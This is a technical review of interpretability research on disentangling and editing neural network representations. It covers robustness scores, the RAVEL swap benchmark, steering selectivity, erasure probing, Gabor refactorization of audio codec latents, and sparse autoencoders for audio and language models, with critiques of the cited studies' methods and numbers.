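Editing activations can give a different result from changing inputs. Suppose one unit encodes the sum of two factors, a + b, and another encodes only b. The second unit looks unentangled because it responds only to b, but raising it by 1 while holding the first unit fixed raises b by 1 and lowers a by 1. Raising the first unit while holding the second fixed changes only a, even though the first unit responds to both factors. The matrix that maps unit edits to factor changes is the inverse of the matrix that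 maps factors to units, and a zero for a given unit and factor in one does not guarantee a zero for that pair in the other.

### Scoring intended effects and side effects

The interventional robustness score, from Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, measures how much other factors can disturb a unit that is supposed to track one factor. To calculate it, a researcher

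1. fixes the factor of interest at one value and averages the unit's activation over the other factors,
2. sets the other factors to each available combination and notes the largest deviation from that average,
3. repeats this for every value of the factor of interest and averages the largest deviations,
4. divides the result by the unit's largest deviation from its overall average when nothing is fixed, and subtracts the quotient from 1.

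Suppose a and b are independent digits from 0 to 9, all equally likely. For a unit that holds a + b, changing b with a fixed moves the activation by up to 4.5 from its average, and changing both digits moves it by up to 9, so the score for a is 1 − 4.5/9 = 0.5. A unit that holds a alone scores 1. A unit that holds 10a + b scores 0.91 for a, even though its exact value also determines b, because the score measures how far other factors move a unit, not whether the unit contains information about them.

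The score uses the largest deviation, so it detects disturbances that averages hide. Suter and colleagues trained five kinds of VAE on images with five known factors. One coordinate tracked an object's size well on average, but changing the object's position or rotation could still change the coordinate considerably. It ranked in the top third on a score based on mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) and in the top fifth on a score based on how useful it is for prediction, but in the bottom 4% for robustness.

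The ranking of whole models also depended on the score. The β-TCVAE came first in robustness, with 0.72, and last in the prediction-based score, with 0.16. Suter and colleagues attribute its low score partly to how the measures treat inactive coordinates.

#### Swapping the attributes of cities

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for testing features in language models by swapping their values between inputs. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. To test a proposed feature for a city's continent, a researcher runs the model on a sentence about Paris and replaces the feature's value with the one from a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature captures only the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that Parisians speak French.

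Two scores measure these requirements. Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other entity's value. Iso is the share of swaps that leave other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of the activations by gradient descent. At each step, it swaps the first k rotated coordinates between two inputs and adjusts the rotation to make the model more likely to give the second input's answer for the target attribute. This optimizes only Cause. A multi-task version also penalizes swaps that change other attributes. The table gives scores for Llama2-7B, a 2023 language model, on entities and prompts that the methods had not seen:

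| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that does nothing provides a baseline for these scores. It has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, for a score of 50%, if the model answers correctly beforehand and the two entities have different values. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below this baseline, and the best method scored only 10 to 16 points above it. Methods with the same average can fail different requirements, so a fair comparison needs both Cause and Iso. Features with more dimensions generally had a higher Cause and a lower Iso.

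The results also depend on the layer. For the country feature found by multi-task DAS, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a test at one layer can't establish how entangled the attributes are throughout the network.

Even a perfect swap score does not prove that a feature is basic. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, but the variable's representation split into parts that recorded which words were present.

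An overly flexible search can also find a match regardless of what the network computes. According to a review in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Sutter and colleagues proved that sufficiently flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm. Restricting DAS to rotations limits this flexibility.

### Features that look separate but steer several concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared what features detect with what they control. They generated sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

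By correlational measures, most features were informative about only one concept, although predicting a concept as accurately as possible generally took about 10 features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective too. For each value of each concept, such as positive sentiment, they took the most correlated feature and set it to five times its largest activation in the training data. They used probes on the final layer to measure how each edit changed the log-odds of every value, which gives a matrix of responses to the edits.

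They defined selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on other concepts. A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the side effects together. When the training data had only a weak correlation between two of the concept values, the averages were:

| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
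| Top-K, which keeps only the largest activations | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE, which trains on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over at least seven values of other concepts, so a typical side effect is less than half as large as the intended one. Some individual features were more selective, with values of up to 1.01 in these conditions.

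The features barely interacted, however. Steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Features that don't interact can still be mixed, with each affecting more than one concept. In the response matrix for a + b and a − b, for example, the effects of the two factors add exactly, although every entry is non-zero.

The disagreement may arise partly because detecting a factor is different from controlling it, as with the units a + b and b above. The strength of the edit may also contribute, since five times the largest normal activation is far outside the range the model usually handles. Gentler steering may avoid some of the side effects. The sentences also came from a simple grammar, so the experiment is a better test of whether steering can fail than of how often it does.

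### When erasing two necessary features appeared to do nothing

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested erasure on natural language inference examples with known answers. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In their dataset, the second sentence replaces a noun phrase in the first with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. The answer depends on the relation between the phrases and on a property of the context called monotonicity. "She saw a dog" entails "She saw an animal", but negation reverses the direction, so "She did not see an animal" entails "She did not see a dog".

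For each feature, they trained a linear classifier to detect it, erased the direction the classifier used, and repeated this until new classifiers did no better than guessing the most common class. They then gave the edited activations to the part of the network that produces the final answer. The two models in the table were versions of RoBERTa that initially answered about 80% of the questions correctly:

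| Erased information | Probe accuracy, first model | Task accuracy, first model | Probe accuracy, second model | Task accuracy, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between phrases | 81% → 40% | +0.1 points | 63% → 26% | +0.1 points |
| Monotonicity | 88% → 41% | −0.1 points | 90% → 47% | 0.0 points |
| Both features | 64% → 21% | +0.3 points | 58% → 8% | −1.7 points |
| The correct answer itself | 78% → 41% | −1.6 points | 83% → 58% | −16.5 points |

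In the last row, erasing the correct answer itself barely affected the first model's answers, so either the erasure was incomplete or the comparison was faulty. It is therefore implausible that the models used neither of the two features that together determine the answer, although the results would mean this if taken at face value.

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the procedure erased too few of the many dimensions, leaving redundant information behind. But that explanation is hard to reconcile with their statement that the final classification layer is linear. A linear layer that still gives the right answer 78% of the time is close to being a linear probe for the answer, yet the new probes reached only 41%. Perhaps the network applies a non-linear step after the edit, or the probes missed linear information that remained.

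They then tried the opposite, keeping only the directions the probes had found and setting everything else to zero. As they added these directions one at a time, accuracy rose sharply for the correct answer and for the two features combined, and almost as sharply for the relation between phrases. For monotonicity, accuracy did not rise clearly faster than when they added other directions. Keeping directions tests whether they are sufficient, while erasing them tests whether they are necessary. In a redundant representation, many sets of directions can be sufficient without any being necessary.

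These tests need several draws of random directions as a control. As few as three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full activations, while other draws did much worse. Erasing a few random directions had no effect, so we can conclude little when erasing a small feature also has no effect.

### Sixteen features in four dimensions

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied erasure in a network small enough to trace each feature's contribution exactly. The network compresses 16 features into 4 dimensions and reconstructs them with a linear map, a bias for each output and a ReLU. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. In the main experiments, features A and B have opposite directions and the encoder is fixed.

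After the network had learned to reconstruct its inputs, the researchers added a penalty on B's output and trained the network further until it almost stopped outputting B. They wanted to know whether the network still represented B, and whether anyone could recover B without confusing it with A.

The opposite directions are an assumption, but training can produce them. In 1,200 networks that learned their own encoders, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs when they occurred independently and in 48% when they never occurred together. Preventing A and B from occurring together also made each feature slightly rarer, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of co-occurrence.

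#### The cost of erasing B while keeping A

Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the directions of A and B. Erasing everything along B's direction leaves A with √(1 − ρ²) of its length. A slanted projection can erase B and keep A intact, but it must stretch some other direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which also amplifies any noise or features in that direction:

| ρ | Length of A left by erasing B's direction | Least stretching needed to keep A intact |
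|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| −0.9 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| −0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |
| −1 | 0 | impossible |

When the directions for features A and B are exactly opposite, any linear map that sends B's direction to zero also sends A's to zero. In 30 such networks, erasing B's direction raised the mean squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046, which is worse than the error of about 0.038 from always guessing A's average. LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear probe could use to predict a feature while distorting the representation as little as possible, gave an error of 0.044. Training the network to suppress B's output left A's error unchanged because it did not alter the shared representation.

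#### Restoring the bias

The silent output still had a useful signal behind its ReLU. In an illustrative case, suppose that B raises the score before the ReLU by its own strength, A lowers it by the same amount, and the suppressed bias is −1.2. Restoring an earlier bias of −0.1 makes B visible again. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score instead of applying the ReLU also produces an output, but for the wrong inputs:

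| Input | Suppressed score | Output with ReLU | Output with restored bias | Output with absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A at 0.8 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Neither | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Samanta and colleagues tested both edits on 100 networks with opposite directions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random input with B produces a higher output than a random input without B, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

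| Edit | AUROC | Squared error when B is present | Squared error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Restored bias | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |

The two edits look equally good on inputs that contain B. They differ on inputs without B, where the absolute value falsely indicates B when A alone is present. Samanta and colleagues compared inputs containing only A with inputs containing only B, and in all 100 networks the absolute value gave a higher output for A. It also falsely indicated B on empty inputs, with an average output of 0.77.

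Restoring the earlier bias only partly recovered B. At a threshold that gave about 1% false positives, B was detected in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it. A bias can make hidden scores visible but can't change their order, so it can't remove interference from A and the other features. It also can't distinguish A at 0.3 from A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, because opposite features on one axis subtract from each other. The edit also requires a saved copy of the earlier bias.

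Other architectures gave different results. With an additional trainable layer, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, because suppression had changed that layer too. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007 but left AUROC at 0.851, meaning the smaller output still ranked the inputs as well as before.

#### What a stronger probe still reads

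When Samanta and colleagues also trained the encoder, the length of B's contribution to the hidden activations shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and the AUROC of a linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

To find the cause, they took networks with a suppressed B output and continued training with different parts of the objective:

| Further training | Length of B's contribution | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of tree probe |
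|---|---|---|---|
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| Only B's output | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

B's contribution therefore shrank because the other outputs were trained, not because its own output was suppressed. B occurs independently of the other features, so it can't help the network predict them, but its direction overlaps theirs and disturbs their readings. Shrinking B reduces this interference.

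The tree probe combines many small decision trees and can detect non-linear patterns. Its AUROC of 0.718 in the first row shows that some information about B survived when the linear probe was close to chance. A calculation from the settings suggests that much of this information came from the roughly 21% of inputs in which none of the other 15 features is present. In these inputs, the hidden activations are exactly zero unless B is present. A probe that detected only these cases would reach an AUROC of about 0.68.

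This signal is fragile. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the hidden activations before suppression, the tree probe fell to 0.506. Their tree analysis, which they describe as exploratory, shows that a failed linear probe does not prove deletion. However, a later layer would have difficulty using a signal this small if its inputs were at all noisy.

### Correlated factors and unusual activations

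If two factors usually occur together, comparing existing inputs can confuse the effect of one with the effect of the other. In an example from Suter and colleagues, a robot learns from objects made by 3D printers that can produce some shapes only in certain colours. Selecting the red objects also selects particular shapes, so a unit that responds only to shape may seem to respond to colour. Setting colour independently of shape avoids this. When that is impossible, a researcher can reweight the existing examples instead, provided the factors don't affect each other and the necessary combinations occur in the data.

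Some swaps require the model to represent an impossible combination of attributes. A city's country determines its continent, for example, so Paris can't be in Asia and still be in France. In Huang and colleagues' tests, all five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes, including country from language and latitude from longitude. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the model or the facts rather than from any one method. Mueller and colleagues controlled the correlations between concepts in their sentences and found that linear probes identified the concepts consistently up to a correlation of 0.5.

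Edits can also create activations that no ordinary input produces. Suppose two units always hold the same value, and the next layer computes both their sum and their difference. The difference is normally zero, but editing one unit makes it non-zero and may change the output through a connection that the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of false success, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is. To test methods for detecting it, the paper modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts.

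Researchers can compare edited activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this comparison for steering, swapping and added noise in the language model Gemma 3. The edited activations were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, while natural pairs at the same positions had length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The cosine between edited and original activations was always above 0.99. The paper describes this as normal, but the natural range started at 0.997, so a cosine above 0.99 doesn't by itself show that the edited activations were within that range. Edits at other positions provide stronger evidence. They shifted the activations by similar amounts without having the same effect on the output, which generic disruption would not explain.

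### How pooling can create or hide mixing

Probes usually take a fixed number of inputs, but texts and recordings vary in length, so researchers often pool activations over positions before training a probe. Pooling can change the result of the test.

When researchers pool activations across time steps, they can mix factors that the network kept separate. If one unit holds a at the first time step and b at the second, a probe that reads the steps separately recovers both. Averaging the two values leaves only (a + b)/2, the same loss as in an average-pooling layer.

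Average pooling can also hide the fact that a unit mixes features. If feature *a* stays at 3 while feature *b* alternates equally between 2 and −2, a unit that computes *a* + *b* alternates between 5 and 1. Its average is 3, the same as *a*, so the pooled unit seems to represent *a* alone.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained detectors for false statements by language models. When the detector pooled the raw activations first, max pooling did worse than average pooling in nine of twelve settings. When a small network processed each token before pooling, max pooling did better in all twelve. In one setting, changing only the order raised the max-pooling detector's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937. The paper suggests that pooling first may destroy relationships between the units at each token that the detector could otherwise use.

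Pooling can also change comparisons between models. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) compared two ways of training a text encoder and found that attention-weighted pooling widened the measured differences between the models more than the other three pooling methods did. *PoolBench* (2026) lists 19 ways to pool activations for probes and steering, including averages over only content words or only names. Two studies that report a probe for the same feature may therefore have tested different representations.

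A probe must also be trained on the kind of activations it will read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) learned a direction from the last token of each text, then applied it to every token and kept the highest score. This worked worse in every case than reading only the last token. The paper notes that directions learned from all the tokens might have done better, so the result doesn't show that the other tokens lacked the information.

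Swapping or steering activations at individual positions avoids averaging, but the researcher must still choose the positions. Huang and colleagues edited only the last token of each entity's name, and they note that the model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers. A failed swap at that last token could mean that the attribute is entangled with others, or that the model also reads it from somewhere else.

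## Re-expressing a trained representation to separate its factors

If a network mixes factors without losing them, a researcher can try to separate them by describing the same activations along different axes, without retraining the network. Cosme-Clifford's July 2026 study of audio encoders uses axes chosen in advance, while a sparse autoencoder learns its axes from the activations. Both approaches produce axes that track known factors to some extent, but there is less evidence that these axes can be used to change one factor without changing the others.

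### The Gabor method step by step

Cosme-Clifford calls the method Gabor Latent Refactorization. It treats each latent channel as a slow signal and splits it into frequency bands, in four steps:

1. Encode the audio, then subtract each channel's average over time and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Pass each channel through a fixed set of Gabor filters. Each filter multiplies a stretch of K successive latent values by a wave that fades in and out, then adds up the products. It does this once with a cosine and once with a sine, which together capture the strength and phase of any activity near the filter's centre frequency.
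3. For each channel, fit the weights that best rebuild the original values from the filter outputs.
4. Pass the rebuilt latent to the model's own quantizer and decoder.

The third step uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. If X holds the filter outputs, with one row per time step, and z holds the channel's original values, the weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀz,

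with λ = 0.0001. Cosme-Clifford fitted them on 1,000 synthetic notes with four harmonics each and fundamentals between 100 and 500 Hz. These weights are the only part that the method learns, and fitting them for all three encoders took less than a minute.

For DAC, the filters are centred every 3 Hz from 1 to 45 Hz. Suppose one channel holds the sum of a 10 Hz wave and a 31 Hz wave. The 10 Hz filter responds almost entirely to the first wave and the 31 Hz filter almost entirely to the second, so their outputs can be used to measure how strong each wave is, which no single latent value can. A researcher could then weaken one wave and keep the other.

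The method can't restore lost information, because two inputs with identical latents also have identical filter outputs. Cosme-Clifford proposes it only for separability and recommends different strides where components have merged.

It also doesn't separate components that share a latent frequency but differ across channels. At DAC's latent rate of 86.13 Hz, the D below middle C (146.83 Hz) and the F♯ above middle C (369.99 Hz) both fold to about 25.4 Hz, so the same filters respond to both. The two notes may produce responses of different strengths across the 1,024 channels, but the method processes each channel separately, so it doesn't expose that difference.

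The rebuilt latents had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with the originals. Cosme-Clifford infers that the encoders organize frequency approximately linearly. However, filters that cover every frequency a channel can hold should be able to rebuild almost any sequence, including random numbers, so the close match is mainly evidence that the filters leave few gaps.

### How much narrower the responses become

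The study reports that the method reduces the narrowest bandwidths from 10–35 times the theoretical resolution limit to 1.5–3 times, but the two ranges use different limits. The first limit is based on the encoder's receptive field, and the second is the latent rate divided by the filter length K. A table note mentions the change, but the abstract does not.

| Encoder | Narrowest before | Narrowest after | Limit used before | Limit used after | Result by the earlier limit |
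|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 14.16 Hz | 6.93 Hz | 1.4 Hz | 4.3 Hz | 10 → 4.9 times |
| DAC | 8.30 Hz | 4.64 Hz | 0.24 Hz | 2.1 Hz | 35 → 20 times |
| Stable Audio | 1.47 Hz | 2.12 Hz | 0.05 Hz | 1.4 Hz | 31 → 45 times |

In hertz, the narrowest response becomes about half as wide for EnCodec and DAC, which is a much smaller improvement. For Stable Audio, it becomes wider. The earlier limits are doubtful because they don't match the receptive fields calculated from the study's appendix.

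The new bandwidths also depend heavily on the chosen filters. Cosme-Clifford faded the filters with a Hann window, which has a half-power width of about 1.44 times the latent rate divided by K. This gives 6.2 Hz for EnCodec, 3.0 Hz for DAC and 2.1 Hz for Stable Audio, before any contribution from the encoder. Longer filters would be narrower in frequency but would blur timing more. The current filters already span 0.23 seconds of sound for EnCodec, 0.48 for DAC and 0.70 for Stable Audio, which is longer than many notes in a fast melody. The study did not measure how well the method works on percussion or environmental sound.

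To show that the peaks come from the signal and not from the filter grid, Cosme-Clifford reports that 91.9% of them lie more than 1 Hz from the nearest filter centre. This is surprisingly high, because only a third of evenly spread peaks would be that far away with centres 3 Hz apart, and only 60% even with EnCodec's 5 Hz spacing.

### The substitution test

The main test of control changes one note in a chord, for example from E to F♯. Cosme-Clifford built chords of pure tones, encoded each chord with DAC before and after the change, and compared the energy at each Gabor filter. A trial succeeded if energy fell at the filter nearest the old note's folded frequency and rose at the filter nearest the new note's. For comparison, Cosme-Clifford also identified the five original channels that responded most to each note alone and checked whether their energy moved in the right directions.

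| Measure | Gabor filters | Original channels |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 200 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Mean cosine similarity between the changes in different chords | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Drop in similarity when the comparison is with a transposed substitution | 0.98 | 0.31 |

The second row measures whether the same substitution produces the same pattern of change in every chord. The third row measures whether that pattern is specific to the notes involved, by comparing it with the pattern for notes 5/4 times as high.

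Despite its name, the test encodes two complete chords and subtracts one set of energies from the other, without substituting anything in the latent. This locates a known change, but it doesn't show that editing those filter outputs would produce the change in the decoded sound. An edit would also have to give the new note a suitable strength and phase in each of 1,024 channels, and the note's frequency alone doesn't determine these values.

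The perfect score is close to what folding predicts for any encoder, so an untrained one would probably also do well. Replacing a note removes energy at the old note's folded frequency and adds energy at the new note's. Cosme-Clifford kept only chords whose other notes folded at least two filters away from both the old and the new note, so the other notes could hardly interfere.

The chords were selected to avoid collisions between Gabor filters but not between the responses of the original channels, so the baseline had no equivalent protection. The two measurements also discard different information, since the Gabor profile combines all channels into one energy per filter, while the baseline averages each channel over time and so ignores the latent frequencies. A Fourier transform of the original channels would have been a fairer comparison. So would a trained linear readout, but Cosme-Clifford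 argues that any linear combination of broad channels stays contaminated by other components. The units a + b and a − b are a counterexample, since their sum responds only to a.

The study describes the baseline's 30% as below a chance level of 50% and attributes this to active interference from the other notes. But a trial succeeds only if two signs are correct, so chance is 25% if the signs are independent and equally likely to be right or wrong. The reported 95% confidence interval, 24% to 37%, includes that value. The interval may be too narrow, because the chords came from only 24 root notes and the study repeated chords when too few met its conditions.

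Five of 41 filters reportedly account for 72% of the change in energy. But the listed centre frequencies imply about 15 filters, and 41 is the length of each DAC filter. If there were 15 filters, five would be a third of them, and the concentration would be much less striking.

### Interpolation between two sounds

Cosme-Clifford's remaining evidence of control comes from blending. The study encodes two sounds with DAC, moves from one latent to the other in a straight line and decodes the points along the way. This can't show an advantage of the Gabor basis, because the filters and the map back are linear. If G stands for the filters, M for the map back and α for the position along the line, then

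MG((1 − α)z₁ + αz₂) = (1 − α)MGz₁ + αMGz₂.

Blending the filter outputs therefore gives the same result as blending the latents before filtering, apart from the normalization step. The appendix describes blending DAC's own latents.

One experiment used 300 pairs of synthetic chords that differed by one note. In the decoded audio, the old note's energy fell and the new note's rose, with a standard deviation across chords of 0.02 to 0.05. The study contrasts this with 0.24 to 0.27 for the original latent space. But this is not a comparison of two bases, because the first range describes decoded sound and the second describes activity in selected latent channels.

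The other experiment covered 1,037 pairs of pitches at least three semitones apart, using recordings of string instruments from NSynth, a collection of single notes. A pair counted as correct if the old pitch lost energy between the start and end of the path and the new pitch gained energy, and 97.3% of pairs were correct. The start and end are DAC's reconstructions of the two recordings, so the score mostly measures whether DAC reproduces a note at the right pitch.

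| Interval | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 semitones | 124 of 129 (96%) | 5 |
| 6–11 semitones | 226 of 231 (98%) | 5 |
| 12–23 semitones | 344 of 359 (96%) | 15 |
| 24 semitones or more | 315 of 318 (99%) | 3 |

In the table, more than half of the errors fall between 12 and 23 semitones. This contradicts the text's claims that accuracy rises steadily with the interval and that errors are concentrated among the smallest intervals, as limited filter resolution would predict. The errors may fall in this range because it includes the octave and the twelfth, where the second or third harmonic of the lower note coincides with the fundamental of the higher one. Energy at the higher pitch therefore might not fall when the lower note replaces the higher one.

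### Sparse autoencoders as a learned basis

A sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, makes no assumption about frequency. A common version computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)), x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where x is the activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, b and c are learned constants, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a learned direction. Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ close to x.

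When only one of the three features at 120 degrees in a plane is active, the ReLU sets the other two readings to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from a single direction. This is only loosely a change of basis, because there are more directions than dimensions and a different few are active for each input. That flexibility lets a sparse autoencoder handle superposition, which no rotation can remove.

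A researcher steers a model by changing one entry of z before decoding. Adding α to entry j moves the reconstruction by α times the jth direction.

In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on latents from the audio codecs EnCodec and WavTokenizer and from the autoencoder used by the music generator DiffRhythm. Linear probes trained on the sparse activations chose the correct pitch from 66 classes 75% to 87% of the time. Loudness and brightness had 20 classes each. Accuracy for loudness was 56% to 63% in EnCodec and 17% to 49% in the other two models, while accuracy for brightness was 17% to 46% across all three. Paek and colleagues report no probes on the original latents, so it's unclear how much the sparse autoencoders contributed to this accuracy.

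They also added the probe weights for a chosen pitch, loudness or brightness to the sparse activations and decoded the result. In an EnCodec example using a recorded chord, the chosen property changed and the others stayed largely the same. The study gives examples but does not report average side effects over many recordings.

### Steering speech

Emotion is harder to isolate than pitch because it affects many acoustic properties at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the speech generator IndexTTS2. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 directions, 32 active at each step, on 56,000 generated utterances, one for each combination of 400 texts, seven emotions and 20 voices.

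Du and colleagues looked for the directions related to an emotion by holding the text and voice fixed and counting how much more often each direction was active in emotional speech than in neutral speech. Several directions responded to each emotion. Raising a small set of them induced the emotion, and lowering them suppressed it. They report that this worked about as well as or better than adding the average difference between emotional and neutral activations.

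They add the same amount to the same set of directions at every time step, so under their own linear approximation the edit is one fixed vector, as in the single-direction steering they contrast with their method. The sparse autoencoder provides a different way to choose that vector and to divide it into parts that a researcher can inspect separately.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar method to five codecs, including EnCodec and DAC, to change a speaker's apparent gender, age and accent. For each group they selected the 30 directions that were active more often than in the contrasting group. At each time step, they set the active directions for the original group to −α and those for the target group to α. Separate classifiers then judged the decoded speech:

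- **Gender** changed most reliably. Speech by women was classified as male with all five codecs. The reverse change was strong with three codecs but weaker with DAC and EnCodec.
- **Age** fell with every codec when the target was younger. When the target was older, the results varied. SpeechTokenizer raised the predicted age of young adults to 52 years, while EnCodec's edits made them sound younger than before.
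- **Accent** shifted more easily from South Asian to North American than the other way round. Stronger edits did not always have larger effects.

In EnCodec, edits towards both youth and age lowered the predicted age, which suggests that part of the effect came from general distortion rather than control of age. Wang and colleagues checked for such effects by steering randomly selected directions, which caused smaller shifts, but they did this only for Mimi, one of the other codecs. Steering also generally made the words harder for a speech recognizer to transcribe and lowered predicted sound quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected directions do not fully isolate speaker traits.

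Whisper, a speech recognition model, sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. In *AudioSAE* (2026), Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues used steering to reduce these errors, changing 100 of the 6,144 directions in a sparse autoencoder trained on Whisper's activations. The rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. With edits three times as strong, false detections nearly disappeared, but the word error rate reached 98.4%.

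Weak edits can also fail. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, found that small changes had no effect on a model that generates written music, because TopK removed them. Suppose TopK keeps two values and the readings are 5, 3 and 1. Raising the third by 1.5 gives 2.5, which TopK still sets to zero. Raising it by 2.5 makes its output jump from 0 to 3.5, and TopK removes the second feature instead. Prokopiou and colleagues used a controller that accumulates the remaining error and strengthens the edit until it passes the threshold. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by editing after TopK.

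### How many directions one property occupies

Aparin and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder spread speech properties across many directions. To erase the spoken letter A, they had to remove 1,152 directions, or 19% of the total. Other vowels remained fairly recognizable until they had removed more than 27%. They describe this as effective disentanglement, but although the removal was somewhat selective, the autoencoder was far from giving each sound its own direction. Fully removing accent took about 2,000 directions.

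They attribute the spread partly to redundancy and partly to speech itself, since accent affects many sounds as well as rhythm and intonation. The training objective could also contribute. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the data came from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A random set of 1,000 directions achieved a better combination of reconstruction error and sparsity than the best set of two. A sparse autoencoder can therefore split a feature into many directions even if that feature has no finer structure.

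The objective can also lead the autoencoder to leave a feature inactive when a more specific one is active. Suppose one direction represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". When "short" appears, both should be active with value 1, giving a penalty of 2 if the penalty is the sum of activations. The autoencoder can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" direction and activate only the latter. The reconstruction is the same, and the penalty falls to 1. The "starts with S" direction then looks reliable on the examples that activate it, but it does not activate on "short". Shi and colleagues call this absorption and describe such a case in the language model Gemma-2-2B.

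### Different runs find different directions

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different directions if they start from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders with 131,000 directions, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their directions between runs. Smaller autoencoders can be more consistent. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of two runs with 3,072 directions each, in which 94% of the directions in one run had a close match in the other.

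For audio, Aparin and colleagues report that more than half of the features recur across runs, based on whether they are active on the same inputs. Their table for HuBERT, a speech model with 12 layers, shows that this depends on the layer:

| HuBERT layer | Features with a match in another run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 12 | 51% |

Unstable directions may still describe something real. If two features always vary within the same plane, one run may produce one pair of axes for that plane and another run may produce a rotated pair. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in language models. The low-dimensional spaces that unstable features occupied recurred across runs, even though the individual features did not. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction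 and prediction. A researcher who wants to edit one factor would therefore have reason to prefer directions that recur across runs, or to treat a recurring subspace as a single unit.

### High scores from nearly random directions

A sparse autoencoder can also score well when training has barely changed its directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on language models by freezing either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or by letting the decoder's directions move only slightly, while training everything else normally. Shi and colleagues report that the restricted versions scored 0.87 on how well verbal descriptions predicted when a direction was active, compared with 0.90 for full training. The restricted versions scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe could read only one direction, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL's attribute swaps.

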